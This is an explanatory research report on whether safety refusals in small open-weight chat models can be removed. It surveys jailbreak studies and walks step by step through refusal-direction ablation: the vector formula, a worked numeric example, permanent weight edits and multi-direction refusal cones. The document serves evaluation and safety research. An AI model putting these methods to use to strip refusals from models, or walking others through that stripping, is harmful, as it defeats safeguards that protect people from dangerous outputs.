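# Is safety in small open language models (2B to 8B parameters) built in or removable, and does architecture matter?

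## What it would mean for a small model's safety to be built in

Anyone can download, run and change the parameters of an open-weight language model, which are the trained numbers that determine its behaviour. To make a chat model, a developer first trains a network to predict text, then trains it further to follow instructions, hold a conversation and decline requests for help with serious harm. Chat models with roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters (2B to 8B) are small enough to run on a laptop, and some run on a phone. Once somebody has downloaded a model, the developer cannot monitor its use or recall it, and the model's own refusals are most of the protection that remains. Those refusals may be part of how the model works, or they may be a superficial addition that the new owner can remove. Experiments can settle which is true, provided researchers decide beforehand what would count as an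 answer.

### The models and where they run

Several developers offer chat models of this size in late 2026. Google DeepMind publishes Gemma 4 in five sizes and aims the two smallest, E2B and E4B, at phones and laptops. The "E" stands for "effective" parameters, the ones the model computes with. E2B computes with 2.3 billion parameters but stores 5.1 billion, because each layer has its own large look-up table, and looking something up takes little computation. E4B computes with 4.5 billion and stores 8 billion. Qwen, the model team of the Chinese company Alibaba, offers Qwen3.5-4B. Alibaba has since released the weights of a next-generation model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026), but at 35 billion parameters it is well above this range.

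The French company Mistral released Ministral 3 for PCs, laptops and Nvidia's Jetson boards, small computers for robots and similar devices. Its technical report, *Ministral 3* (2026), describes models of 3B, 8B and 14B. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, publishes its training data along with its models. Ai2's *Olmo 3* announced its current family in November 2025, and Olmo Hybrid, a 7B model of a different design, followed in March 2026. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* describes its latest small release, a set of base models of up to 2.7B. These have had no chat training, so they have no trained refusals to remove. Much of the research concerns older models, including Meta's Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B and Microsoft's Phi-3.

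These models need very little hardware. Google lists its phone-ready Gemma 4 E2B file at 2.58 gigabytes. The model writes 56 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second on an iPhone 17 Pro and 8 on a Raspberry Pi 5, a hobbyist's computer. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that this makes oversight harder. A company that serves a model from its own computers can trace requests and filter answers, but a model running offline on a phone leaves no such trail, and the phone has little power to spare for a second model that checks the first.

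### How a chat model comes to refuse

Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts the network's parameters to predict each next token in a very large body of text. The network learns grammar, facts and skills, including some harmful ones. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives and does not reliably refuse harmful requests.

Everything after that is post-training. Ai2's *OLMo Hybrid 7B* lists typical stages for the Olmo 3 7B chat model. The network first imitates example conversations (supervised fine-tuning), then learns from pairs of better and worse replies (direct preference optimisation, a form of preference training), and finally practises on tasks whose answers a program can check. Refusal training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to decline harmful requests, usually through examples and preferences mixed in with the rest. Developers can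 also act earlier, as Google DeepMind did when it filtered Gemma 4's pretraining text for child sexual abuse material, some personal information and content that breaks its safety policies.

Most chat models are transformers, a kind of network that processes text in a stack of layers. It turns each token into a list of numbers, and every layer revises the list. Qwen3.5-4B, for instance, has 32 layers and uses 2,560 numbers per token. The list for one token at one layer is an activation. In a standard transformer a layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP, which works on each token separately. Neither part overwrites the list. Each adds its output to what is already there:

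new activation = old activation + attention output + MLP output

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the network converts the sum into a probability for every possible next token.

Nearly everything a layer passes to later layers goes through the residual stream, so a researcher can read the stream while the model handles a harmful request, subtract something from it, and see whether the refusal disappears. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran this test with the refusal direction, which is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones.

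### Robustness, entanglement and absence

People who call a model's safety built in may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that refusal is robust, meaning the model keeps refusing even when a user writes a jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to bypass refusal. A stronger claim is that refusal is entangled with general ability, so removing it would also damage the model's reasoning or fluency. The third is that the model lacks dangerous knowledge. A model that never learned how to make a nerve agent cannot explain how to make one, whether or not it refuses.

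When users can only send prompts to a model through a company's interface, its safety depends mostly on robustness. Someone who downloads a model can also edit its weights. For open-weight models, safety is built in if removing it requires costly retraining or reduces the model's general ability, or if it comes from the model lacking the harmful ability. Safety is removable if someone can cheaply remove the refusals and keep the model about as capable as before.

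Google DeepMind and Mistral publish the base model alongside the chat model, so the natural way to judge how hard it is to remove the chat model's safety is to compare it with the work of teaching the base model to chat without teaching it to refuse. If removal took more work than that, anyone who wanted a model without the safety training would start from the base model instead. This limits how deeply post-training can build safety in. The only exception is safety that comes from the base model itself lacking an ability.

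The table lists six kinds of test relevant to the question. It gives the result to expect from each test if refusal is a thin, removable addition, and the result to expect under each of the three claims.

| Test | Thin addition | Robust refusal | Entangled with ability | Harmful ability absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile prompts: the user disguises or reframes the request | Refusal often gives way | Refusal holds | No prediction, since a prompt changes no weights | The model may comply, but the answer is useless |
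| Prefill: the user starts the model's reply for it | The model carries on from the words it was given | The model turns back to a refusal partway through | No prediction | The reply continues fluently without working content |
| Removing a direction from the activations | Refusal goes and ability stays | No prediction, since robustness concerns prompts | Refusal goes only as ability falls | Refusal goes and the answers stay useless |
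| Deleting weights | A small set of weights carries refusal and little else | No prediction | No set of weights removes refusal alone | Refusal goes and the answers stay useless |
| Further training | A few examples and little computing undo refusal | No prediction | Undoing refusal takes long training or costs ability | Refusal goes quickly, but the ability returns only if the training teaches the missing subject |
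| Eliciting knowledge, for example with an exam on the dangerous subject | The knowledge is there | The knowledge is there | The knowledge is there | Scores stay near those of guesswork, even after some coaching |

Refusals can disappear whether safety training only thinly covered a harmful ability or the model never had that ability. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by examining what the model writes after it stops refusing. An experiment that measures only the fall in refusals can show that they were removable, but not whether the model became dangerous.

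One successful removal that takes little effort is enough to show that a model's refusals are removable, but a failed attempt shows only that one method did not work with the effort the researchers gave it. Someone may later find a better method, so claims that safety is built in deserve more suspicion and become more credible only as different kinds of attack fail.

### What "architecture" refers to

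The question of whether safety varies by architecture is also ambiguous, because "architecture" has more than one meaning. In the most basic sense, it is how a network moves information between words. Attention lets each token draw directly on the activations of earlier tokens. Recurrent and state-space networks instead keep a running summary of fixed size and update it with each token. Hybrids combine the two because, according to Ai2's *Introducing Olmo Hybrid* (2026), attention is good at recalling precise details from earlier in a text, while recurrent layers track a changing state efficiently. In Qwen3.5-4B, 24 of the 32 layers use a recurrent method called Gated DeltaNet and the other 8 use attention.

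A hybrid architecture could affect refusal because information about the request travels to the start of the reply by a different route. But a hybrid's layers still add their outputs to a residual stream, so a method that edits the stream can be applied to either design.

"Architecture" can also refer to details of the layers. Gemma 4 E2B and E4B use attention throughout, but they interleave layers that attend to only the previous 512 tokens with layers that attend to the whole text. Models can also be dense or a mixture of experts. A dense model uses all its layers' parameters for every token, while a mixture of experts has many alternative sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token. One of the larger Gemma 4 models uses 8 of its 128 experts at a time.

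People often use "architecture" as shorthand for model family, for example when they conclude from a table of scores that Gemma is safer "by architecture" than Qwen. A family is one developer's line of models, so families can differ in training data and recipe as well as design. A family can also include more than one design, as Qwen does: Qwen2.5 consists of standard transformers, while Qwen3.5-4B is a hybrid. Wang and colleagues use "series" for successive versions within a family, and they left recurrent and state-space designs such as Mamba and RWKV out of their survey. Differences between the families they tested therefore cannot be differences between attention and its alternatives.

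Comparing model families cannot separate the effect of architecture from the effect of training, because families differ in both. Among the models that Arditi and colleagues studied, the Llama and Gemma models had all gone through preference training, while the Qwen and Yi models had learned to refuse from fine-tuning without it. If Llama's refusals proved harder to remove than Qwen's, the cause could be the architecture, the preference training, the choice of training examples or something in the pretraining text. Testing more models from each family would not separate these causes. An experimenter has to hold one factor fixed, either by giving several architectures the same training or by training one architecture in several ways.

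Released models rarely come in pairs that differ only in architecture. The closest pair is Olmo 3 7B and Olmo Hybrid 7B, which are about the same size and both come from Ai2, but the finished chat models also differ in training. Ai2 lists a final stage of training on tasks whose results can be checked for the standard model but not for the hybrid, whose training stopped after preference optimisation. It would be fairer to compare the two models as they were after preference optimisation, and Ai2 has published both of those versions.

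### Counting refusals

Two numbers recur in this research. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer under a given attack. Residual refusal is the share that a model still refuses after someone has tried to remove its refusals. The two need not add up to 100 per cent. Suppose an edited model receives 100 harmful requests, refuses 20, answers 50 harmfully and responds to the other 30 with nonsense or harmless evasion. Its residual refusal is 20 per cent and its attack success rate is 50 per cent. Counting every reply that isn't a refusal as harmful would wrongly raise the attack success rate to 80 per cent.

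The simplest way to count refusals is to search for stock phrases. Arditi and colleagues scored a reply as a refusal if it contained wording such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". This catches memorised refusals well, but it misclassifies replies that apologise and then give the instructions anyway, or that decline in unusual words. It also doesn't measure whether a reply makes sense. They therefore added a second score from Llama Guard 2, a model that Meta trained to detect harmful content. The two scores can support different conclusions. If a clumsy edit makes a model produce gibberish, the phrase search will find no refusals, but Llama Guard 2 will find no harmful content either.

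Automatic judges make mistakes, some of them caused by the way small models write. Wang and colleagues found that these models often produce repetitive or messy text, in which a person can recognise harmful content that an automatic judge may miss, so they measured repetition and fluency as well as harm. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) cites earlier work that found the opposite error, with common jailbreak evaluations overstating how well the attacks worked. Percentages from studies with different judges are therefore not directly comparable, and a gap of a few points between them means little.

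The limit on reply length also matters. Arditi et al. and Wang et al. both stopped each reply at 512 tokens, which was ample for older chat models. Qwen3.5-4B writes out its reasoning before it answers unless the user switches this off, so a 512-token limit could end the reply before the answer begins.

### Why small models might be weaker

One reason to expect small models to refuse less reliably is that they have fewer parameters, and so less room to learn refusal on top of everything else. Canale reports earlier work in which models below about 10B lost some general ability after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of preference training, whereas models of 13B and 52B gained. A developer who sees that loss has a motive to apply such training lightly. But larger models are more vulnerable to one type of jailbreak, in which the user fills a long prompt with examples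 of a model complying. They need fewer examples than small models do before they comply too.

Wang and colleagues also point to how developers make small models. Many come from compressing a larger model, from distillation (training on a larger model's outputs), or from both. Mistral made Ministral 3 by repeatedly pruning a network (cutting parts out of it) and then training what was left by distillation. If the outputs used for distillation are mostly ordinary helpful answers, the small model may learn the larger model's abilities but little of its caution. This is plausible, but a developer could just as well include plenty of refusals in those outputs.

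The last reason is that small models may get less safety data. Outsiders can seldom check this. Google DeepMind tested Gemma 4 without external filters and reports "minimal policy violations" at every size, but gives no rates. Qwen's published benchmark tables for Qwen3.5-4B include no test of refusal.

The evidence that small size itself makes models vulnerable is weak. Among models from 135 million to 5 billion parameters, Wang and colleagues found that vulnerability was closely related to the details of training and not to size. Canale cites a similar finding that resistance to jailbreaks was unrelated to size within model families from 7B to 70B. That range barely overlaps with 2B to 8B, so the finding has little bearing on whether a 2B model refuses less reliably than an 8B one.

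## Fifty-nine small models tested with hostile prompts

In an unusually broad test, Wang and colleagues found that a model's vulnerability is more closely related to its training than to its size. They first posted the study in 2025 and published it at ACM CCS, a computer security conference, in November 2026. They asked 59 chat models from 15 families 70 harmful questions, five from each of 14 risk categories. The models were released between April 2023 and April 2025 and have 135 million to 5 billion parameters, but only 18 have 2 billion or more. All are transformers, because the researchers excluded Mamba and RWKV.

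They asked each question in 12 ways, which they count as 12 attacks, although one is just the plain question. Some attacks wrap the question in a human-written template, such as a role-play. In PAIR, a second language model keeps rewriting the question based on the target model's answers. Five methods use the target's own weights to search for text that, when added after the question, makes the model more likely to comply. In Crescendo, the attacker starts with harmless conversation and works towards the request over several turns. A classifier from HarmBench, a widely used jailbreak test, then marked each answer as harmful or not.

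Across the 12 attacks, 61.0 per cent of the models gave harmful answers more than 40 per cent of the time on average. When the questions were plain, 37.3 per cent of the models answered over half of them. The 18 models of 2B and above did better. Nine had an average above 40 per cent, and only two, Meituan's MobileLLaMA-2.7B and Databricks' Dolly-v2-3B, answered most of the plain questions. The table gives attack success rates for some of the 18.

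| Model tested by Wang and colleagues | Plain questions | Average over 12 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 14.3% | 27.5% |
| MiniCPM3-4B | 15.7% | 35.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 11.4% | 38.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 27.1% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.9% | 40.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.3% | 43.2% |
| Dolly-v2-3B | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| StableLM-Zephyr-3B | 30.0% | 53.0% |
| H2O-Danube3-4B | 48.6% | 53.9% |

With few exceptions, the Llama 3.2, Gemma, Phi, Qwen and MiniCPM models refused most plain questions, while most models in the StableLM, H2O-Danube, TinyLlama and SmolLM families did not. Even the families that did well were vulnerable to persistent attacks. PAIR succeeded on 72.9 per cent of the questions with both Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. Each of the 59 models failed on more than a third of the questions under at least one attack.

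### Low scores that come from incapacity

Gemma-3-270M, one of the smallest models, had the lowest average, at 20.1 per cent. Two attacks that rely on long, elaborate prompts never worked on it, but they worked 87.1 and 92.9 per cent of the time on Gemma-3-1B, the next size up. The smaller model probably cannot follow the prompts, since Google is unlikely to have trained it to refuse so much better.

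Wang and colleagues found support for this explanation when they scored how relevant the replies were to the harmful request. The families that best resisted complicated attacks also gave the least relevant replies. The two MobiLlama models answered more than half of the plain questions, but Crescendo worked on them less than 10 per cent of the time because they lost track of the conversation. Such models resist Crescendo only because they are incompetent, and an attacker could ask them directly instead.

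Across the 59 models, the rank correlation between size and average attack success was +0.11, on a scale from −1 to +1, which is indistinguishable from no relationship. But that average combines attacks for which the relationship differs. For the two attacks that defeated Gemma-3-1B, the correlations were +0.44 and +0.50, so larger models tended to be easier to break. For plain harmful questions it was −0.21, a slight tendency in the other direction that could be chance. The split is sharper for general ability. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge, were much less likely to answer plain harmful questions (−0.71) and more likely to comply with elaborate attacks (+0.55 for one of them).

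StableLM is the clearest case in which size seems to have mattered. The two StableLM 2 models of 1.6B answered 75.7 and 61.4 per cent of the plain questions, while StableLM-2-12B-Chat, which the researchers tested for comparison, answered 18.6 per cent. The larger model's advantage shrank under attack, and one of the elaborate prompts broke it 94.3 per cent of the time, more often than either of the small ones. This pattern does not hold generally. Qwen3-14B did barely better than Qwen3-4B on plain questions, and their averages over all 12 attacks were 40.6 and 40.5 per cent.

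### The evidence that training matters

Some of the models come in two versions, one trained with supervised fine-tuning alone and one also trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Wang and colleagues found that the version without DPO was 10 to 40 per cent more robust in most of these pairs. MiniCPM-2B answered 18.6 per cent of plain questions after fine-tuning alone and 45.7 per cent after DPO. The DPO versions often began with a refusal and then complied.

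The researchers attribute this result to developers choosing preference pairs that reward helpfulness and including too few in which the better reply was a refusal. If so, the problem is the data, not DPO. Their comparison cannot separate the effects of the two because they tested existing models. That would require an experiment that trains models on the same safety data using different methods.

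Three distilled 1.5B models allow a cleaner comparison. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek's much larger R1 model, had an average attack success rate of 28.9 per cent. The other two were distilled from the same family of teachers but were also trained on examples of reasoning about safety, and their averages were 6.7 and 1.6 per cent. Since size and teacher are much the same, the safety examples are the most likely cause of the difference.

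In the study's only direct intervention, adversarial training, the researchers trained three of the weakest models to refuse prompts produced by one of the attacks. The average success rate of attacks on these models fell from 58 to 10 per cent with no change to their size or architecture, so training can make a small model much harder to jailbreak. Attacks resembling the training examples almost stopped working, but Crescendo worked about as often as before. Although the training made the models resist certain kinds of prompt, it didn't remove the harmful knowledge, and other kinds of prompt could still elicit it.

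The rest of the evidence for the role of training is observational, and with 70 questions, a single answer changes a score by 1.4 percentage points. The study is good evidence that small models vary enormously and that parameter count poorly predicts which ones refuse, but weaker evidence about which part of training is responsible.

### Does the pattern hold for larger models?

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 open models from 3B to 235B and also found no consistent effect of size. The larger Gemma 3 models were safer than the smaller ones, but in the Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS families, attacks succeeded more often on larger models. Safety differed widely between families. OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Google's Gemma 3 did best, while models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, Mistral 7B v0.3 and ByteDance's Seed-OSS did worst.

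For each set of questions, Li and colleagues took a model's worst result under several attacks. That result usually came from a prefill, so the ranking doesn't quite measure resistance to hostile prompts. A model could rank badly despite refusing most prompts that a user might send it.

A family's ranking is also a poor guide to how its future releases will perform. Ministral-3-14B had a far lower attack success rate than Mistral 7B v0.3, which came out two years earlier. The newer model is twice the size, but size had no consistent effect elsewhere, so a change in Mistral's training is the more likely reason.

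In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about size. They ran 46 tests on 121 models and found that overall scores rose quickly up to about 4B parameters and then levelled off. They suggest that a model needs a certain size to learn complex safety behaviour, and that beyond that size the developer's training choices matter more. But the overall score averages nine measures, including factual accuracy, secure programming and privacy. The scores for resisting jailbreaks follow no common pattern. Higher is better in both columns.

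| Family and sizes tested by Deniz and colleagues | Overall score, smallest to largest | Jailbreak score, smallest to largest |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5: 0.8B, 2B, 4B, 9B, 27B | 59.0, 63.5, 73.4, 74.9, 76.3 | 54.5, 62.8, 98.6, 98.8, 99.5 |
| Gemma 3: 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | 61.1, 65.4, 69.4, 70.5 | 53.5, 49.2, 49.7, 48.0 |
| Gemma 4: E2B, E4B, 31B | 68.4, 71.4, 80.0 | 45.6, 52.9, 73.6 |
| Llama 3: 1B, 3B, 8B, 70B | 63.9, 71.8, 72.8, 74.0 | 67.6, 58.3, 55.4, 47.8 |

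Only Qwen3.5's jailbreak scores climb steeply as model size increases and then level off at 4B. Gemma 3's hardly change, Gemma 4's keep rising and Llama's fall. Size alone seems unlikely to explain Qwen3.5's abrupt jump from 62.8 at 2B to 98.6 at 4B. Deniz and colleagues cut replies off at 2,048 tokens, which may have stopped the 4B model while it was still reasoning. On a separate measure of whether models handle harmful requests safely, the 4B model scored lower than the 2B model, at 85.2 compared with 96.3.

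In the same study, distilling DeepSeek-R1's reasoning into Llama-3.1-8B lowered its jailbreak score from 55.4 to 43.9 and its safety score from 96.6 to 73.4. This large loss occurred without a change in size or architecture, and it agrees with the two other studies' findings on distillation.

*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026) provides the best evidence that size matters. Pal wrapped 400 harmful requests in published jailbreak templates and sent them to 12 models. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the attack success rate fell from 70.8 per cent at 0.5B to 51.2 per cent at 7B and 12.6 per cent at 72B. Among Llama models, it fell from 65.6 per cent at 1B to 17.4 per cent at 70B.

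Most of the fall is between the small models and the very large ones, but that comparison has a serious weakness. Pal ran the small models locally, with their weights compressed to 4 bits, but reached the large ones through online services, which may filter requests and use different settings. Filtering is harder to rule out as an explanation than compression, because Wang and colleagues found that compressing Qwen2.5 models made them slightly harder to attack.

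Pal checked a tenth of the automatic judge's verdicts by hand and found that it was least reliable for the models with the highest attack success rates. Almost a third of Qwen2.5-0.5B's replies were neither clear refusals nor clear compliance. Subtracting all such replies would reduce its attack success rate to 39.7 per cent, still well above that of the 72B model. Templates written by people succeeded only 14.9 per cent of the time when Wang and colleagues tried them on Qwen2.5-0.5B. The two studies used different questions, templates and sampling settings, as well as different judges.

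In both studies, models of similar size differed widely. In Pal's tests, the 3.8B Phi-3.5-mini had an attack success rate of 25.4 per cent, less than half that of Llama-3.2-3B, although the gap narrows if confused replies are left out. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven models and found a rate of 62.0 per cent for Mistral's 7B model and 18.4 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. Larger models tended to do better in that study too, but with only seven models the trend could easily be due to chance.

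One way to reconcile these findings is that larger models are safer only when their developers train them to refuse. Canale cites earlier work on models from 2.7B to 52B, in which models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback became harder to attack as size increased, while those trained without it showed no trend. From 2B to 8B, training differs enough between developers to hide any effect of size.

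### Differences that come from chance

All of these comparisons use a released model to represent its family or training recipe. Each release is a single checkpoint (one saved set of weights from one training run). If the developer repeated the run, the new model might refuse different requests.

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how much models trained the same way differ in which jailbreaks work on them. They started with 75 models of 1B parameters that other researchers had pretrained, three on each of 25 collections of text. The three models in each group differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's starting values and the order of the training text. Chang and colleagues gave each model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, to produce 150 chat models.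 Each chat model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and the researchers recorded how often it failed to refuse each prompt.

They then correlated these records between pairs of models, correcting for the randomness of sampling. A correlation of 1 would mean that the same prompts broke both models.

| What the two models shared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The pretraining run, its text and the safety training | 0.984 |
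| The pretraining text and the safety training | 0.811 |
| The safety training only | 0.779 |

Repeating the safety training made almost no difference, but repeating the pretraining made a substantial one, and changing the text as well added little. Pretraining one of the models again from the same seed gave a correlation of only 0.844, so the particular seed was not responsible. Computers do not repeat the arithmetic of training exactly, and the small discrepancies appear to be enough to make a run turn out differently.

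Which jailbreaks work on a model depends partly on its base model, even though the base model had not yet learned to refuse. The pattern persisted when Chang and colleagues replaced the safety data with other public data. So refusal training does not protect every model in the same way. The experiment did not test how hard that protection is to remove.

The choice of pretraining text has more effect on how often a model breaks than on which prompts break it. It accounted for 49 per cent of the variation between models in how often they broke, though the margin of error was wide (12 to 70 per cent). The pretraining run accounted for 32 per cent and the repeat of safety training for the remaining 19 per cent. When the researchers ranked two collections of text using one model from each, they got the order wrong 23.4 per cent of the time, judged against the average of all six models per collection.

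When a single model's failure rate was used to estimate the rate for its training recipe, the standard error was 3.44 points. The difference between two single models would then have a standard error of almost 5 points, so a gap of less than about 10 could plausibly be chance. If released models vary by a similar amount, some gaps in the 59-model study are far too large to come from chance variation in training. For example, Phi-4-mini's average is 25 points below StableLM-Zephyr-3B's. But Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B are within about 2 points of one another, which is too close to rank their developers' methods.

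Rankings of attacks are even less stable. Chang and colleagues compared 91 jailbreak templates and found that the one that worked best on a model also worked best on a second model, pretrained separately on the same text, in only 27 per cent of pairs. When only the safety training was repeated, the best template stayed the same in 67 per cent of pairs. A report that a model family is especially weak against a certain template may therefore be true of only one checkpoint.

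These figures come from 1B models, below the 2B to 8B range, and the researchers counted failures to refuse without checking whether the answers were harmful. Their judge also missed many refusals. A check against human labels lowered the average failure rate from 52.8 to 27.8 per cent, although those labels also showed the difference between pretraining runs. Nobody has repeated the experiment at 7B, where each pretraining run would cost far more.

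Chance also affects safety after pretraining. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned a 1B Llama model on the same ordinary data five times. In the most extreme case, its harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the random seed. A finished model's answers also vary, because most chat programs pick each word partly at random. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that testing each prompt only once gives the wrong verdict on 7.6 per cent of prompts. An attacker can exploit this variation by repeating a prompt the model has refused.

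This matters mainly to anyone who wants to credit a developer's method or an architecture for the results, since that requires several training runs of each. Someone choosing a model to download needs to know only how that particular file behaves.

### What a prompt test can establish

A failure is more informative than a pass. Dolly-v2-3B answered three-quarters of the plain questions, so it was never robust and has little refusal behavior to remove.

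Passing a test with plain questions is much weaker evidence. Pal found that such a test ranked the 12 models in nearly the same order as a test with jailbreak templates, but badly understated the danger. Qwen2.5-7B's attack success rate rose from 8.8 to 51.2 per cent when the templates were added. Passing a test with many attacks is better evidence, provided the model understood the prompts. Even then, it shows only how the model responds to prompts, and editing the model could still remove its refusals even if it had refused every question in these studies.

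## Thirteen chat models whose refusals depend on one direction

In 2024 Arditi and colleagues reported that refusal in 13 chat models depends on a single direction in the activations, and that the models answer most harmful requests once that direction is removed. Someone who has a model's weights can therefore get past its refusals without a clever prompt. Much of the later work on removing refusals builds on this result or disputes its account of how refusal works.

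The 13 models range from 1.8B to 72B parameters and come from Google, Meta, Alibaba and 01.AI, the Chinese company behind the Yi models. Six of them fall between 2B and 8B: Gemma 2B and 7B, Yi 6B, Llama-2 7B, Qwen 7B and Llama-3 8B. All 13 are transformers.

### How to find a direction and remove it

An activation is a list of numbers, so one can picture it as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. A direction is a way of moving through that space. The refusal direction, r, is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones, with both recorded at the same layer and the same place in the prompt. Features that vary within both sets of requests, such as length, mostly cancel out. What remains is whatever consistently differs between the two. Dividing r by its own length gives u, which points the same way and has length one. Ablation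 then replaces each activation x with

x' = x − (u·x)u

The dot product u·x is the sum of the products of the two lists' matching entries. It measures how far x extends in the direction u. Subtracting that amount of u from x reduces x's component along u to zero and leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged.

Suppose activations had two numbers instead of thousands. The average is (4, 1) for harmful requests and (0, 1) for harmless ones, so r = (4, 0) and u = (1, 0). A new request produces the activation (3, 2). Its dot product with u is 3 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 3, and ablation gives (3, 2) − 3 × (1, 0) = (0, 2). Ablation sets the first number, which distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, to zero and leaves the second unchanged.

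This example is simpler than a real model because its harmless average has a first number of zero. If the averages were (5, 1) and (1, 1), r and u would not change, but ablation would still reduce the first number to 0, although it is 1 for a typical harmless request. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) notes that the basic method has this flaw and that a more elaborate model of refusal accounts for the harmless average's offset from zero.

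Arditi and colleagues ablated the direction at every layer and every token, because otherwise a later layer could add the component back. They also made a permanent version by changing the weights so that no layer can write anything along u. This has the same effect as ablating the activations and needs no further training or examples of harmful answers.

### Why they also added the direction

A difference between averages is only a correlation, so the direction might track the subject of a request without affecting refusal. Ablation tests whether the direction is necessary for refusal. If it is, the model should stop refusing when the direction is removed. Adding r to the activations for a harmless request tests whether the direction is sufficient, in which case the model should refuse the request. In the two-number example, adding r to (0, 2) gives (4, 2), whose first number matches the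 harmful average.

Either test alone could mislead. A crude edit that ruined a model's ability to use language would also stop it from refusing. And pushing hard enough in some direction might trigger a refusal through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

Arditi and colleagues tested removal on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. Ablating the direction sharply reduced refusals in all 13 models. Llama Guard 2 also classified far more of the replies as unsafe, so the models were not just producing gibberish. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the physical benefits of yoga and treated the subject as dangerous.

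The researchers chose each model's direction from many candidates, taken at different layers and prompt positions, by testing which one best removed and induced refusals on a separate set of requests. They describe the result as an existence proof. Each model has at least one direction that can remove and induce refusals, but the method may not find the best one, and the result doesn't show how many others there are.

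### The cost to general ability

Arditi and colleagues gave the permanently edited models standard exams in general knowledge, science and school mathematics and found little change in their scores, which suggests that refusal is largely separate from general ability. Gemma 7B scored 51.7 per cent on MMLU before the edit and 51.8 per cent after. Only Qwen 7B and Yi 34B had score changes too large to put down to chance.

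Scores did fall on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. Some of its questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, where a good answer can resemble a refusal. The drop could mean that truthfulness and refusal share some internal mechanisms, or that the averaged direction is imprecise and removing it also removes some unrelated information.

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) provide a way to tell these apart. They began with a random direction and adjusted it step by step until removing it made the model answer harmful requests and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. They also penalised any direction whose removal changed the model's replies to harmless requests. The table gives TruthfulQA scores for the 2B to 8B models they tested.

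| Model | Unedited | Averaged direction removed | Optimised direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 55.8 | 47.8 | 51.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57.2 | 54.2 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.1 | 58.7 | 60.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.8 | 48.7 | 51.0 |

Across all seven of their models, the optimised directions reduced the loss by 40 per cent on average while removing refusals about as well. So a substantial part of the loss occurred because the averaged direction was imprecise. In this test, entanglement can explain at most the remaining loss, which is 4.4 points for Gemma 2 2B and less for the other three, and a better search might reduce that further.

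### A system prompt that brought refusals back

Arditi and colleagues also tested the permanently edited models on 159 requests from HarmBench. With each model's default system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation, edited Qwen 7B gave harmful answers to 79.2 per cent of the requests and edited Llama-2 7B to only 22.6 per cent. The gap disappeared when the models ran without system prompts. Llama-2's default prompt is a long instruction to avoid harmful and unethical answers, while Qwen's is little more than a statement that it is a helpful assistant.

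| Edited model | Harmful answers with default system prompt | Without system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

With 159 requests, the remaining five-point difference between the two 7B models could easily be chance. Anyone who saw only the first column might have concluded that Llama-2's design or training made its refusals much harder to remove.

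The contrast also means that the edit did not remove every way of refusing. An edited Llama-2 model could still refuse when its system prompt included instructions to do so, probably because following instructions is a separate ability that the edit left intact. This offers no protection against someone who downloads the model, because that person also writes the system prompt. But if a company unknowingly builds a product on an edited model, an explicit safety instruction might restore some of the missing refusals.

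### One direction or several

Wollschläger and colleagues disputed the idea that refusal has only one direction. They searched for regions in which every direction controls refusal. These regions are cones, which contain every direction made by adding together non-negative amounts of a few basic directions. If the basic directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), for example, the cone includes (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8). The team found refusal cones with up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models.

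Larger cones were less reliable. The researchers drew 256 directions from each cone and removed them one at a time, and more of these removals failed in cones with more dimensions. For Gemma 2 2B, performance dropped markedly beyond four dimensions. Larger Qwen2.5 models supported larger cones, but this may only be because their activations are larger. The 14B model uses 5,120 numbers per token, and the 1.5B model uses 1,536.

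Directions at right angles can still belong to a single mechanism, because later layers mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one direction often weakened another at right angles to it. They therefore looked for pairs in which removing either direction did not change the other's strength at any layer. They found several such directions in each model. The directions found later were less effective on their own, but removing several together worked better than removing one. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more worked better than removing the original averaged direction.

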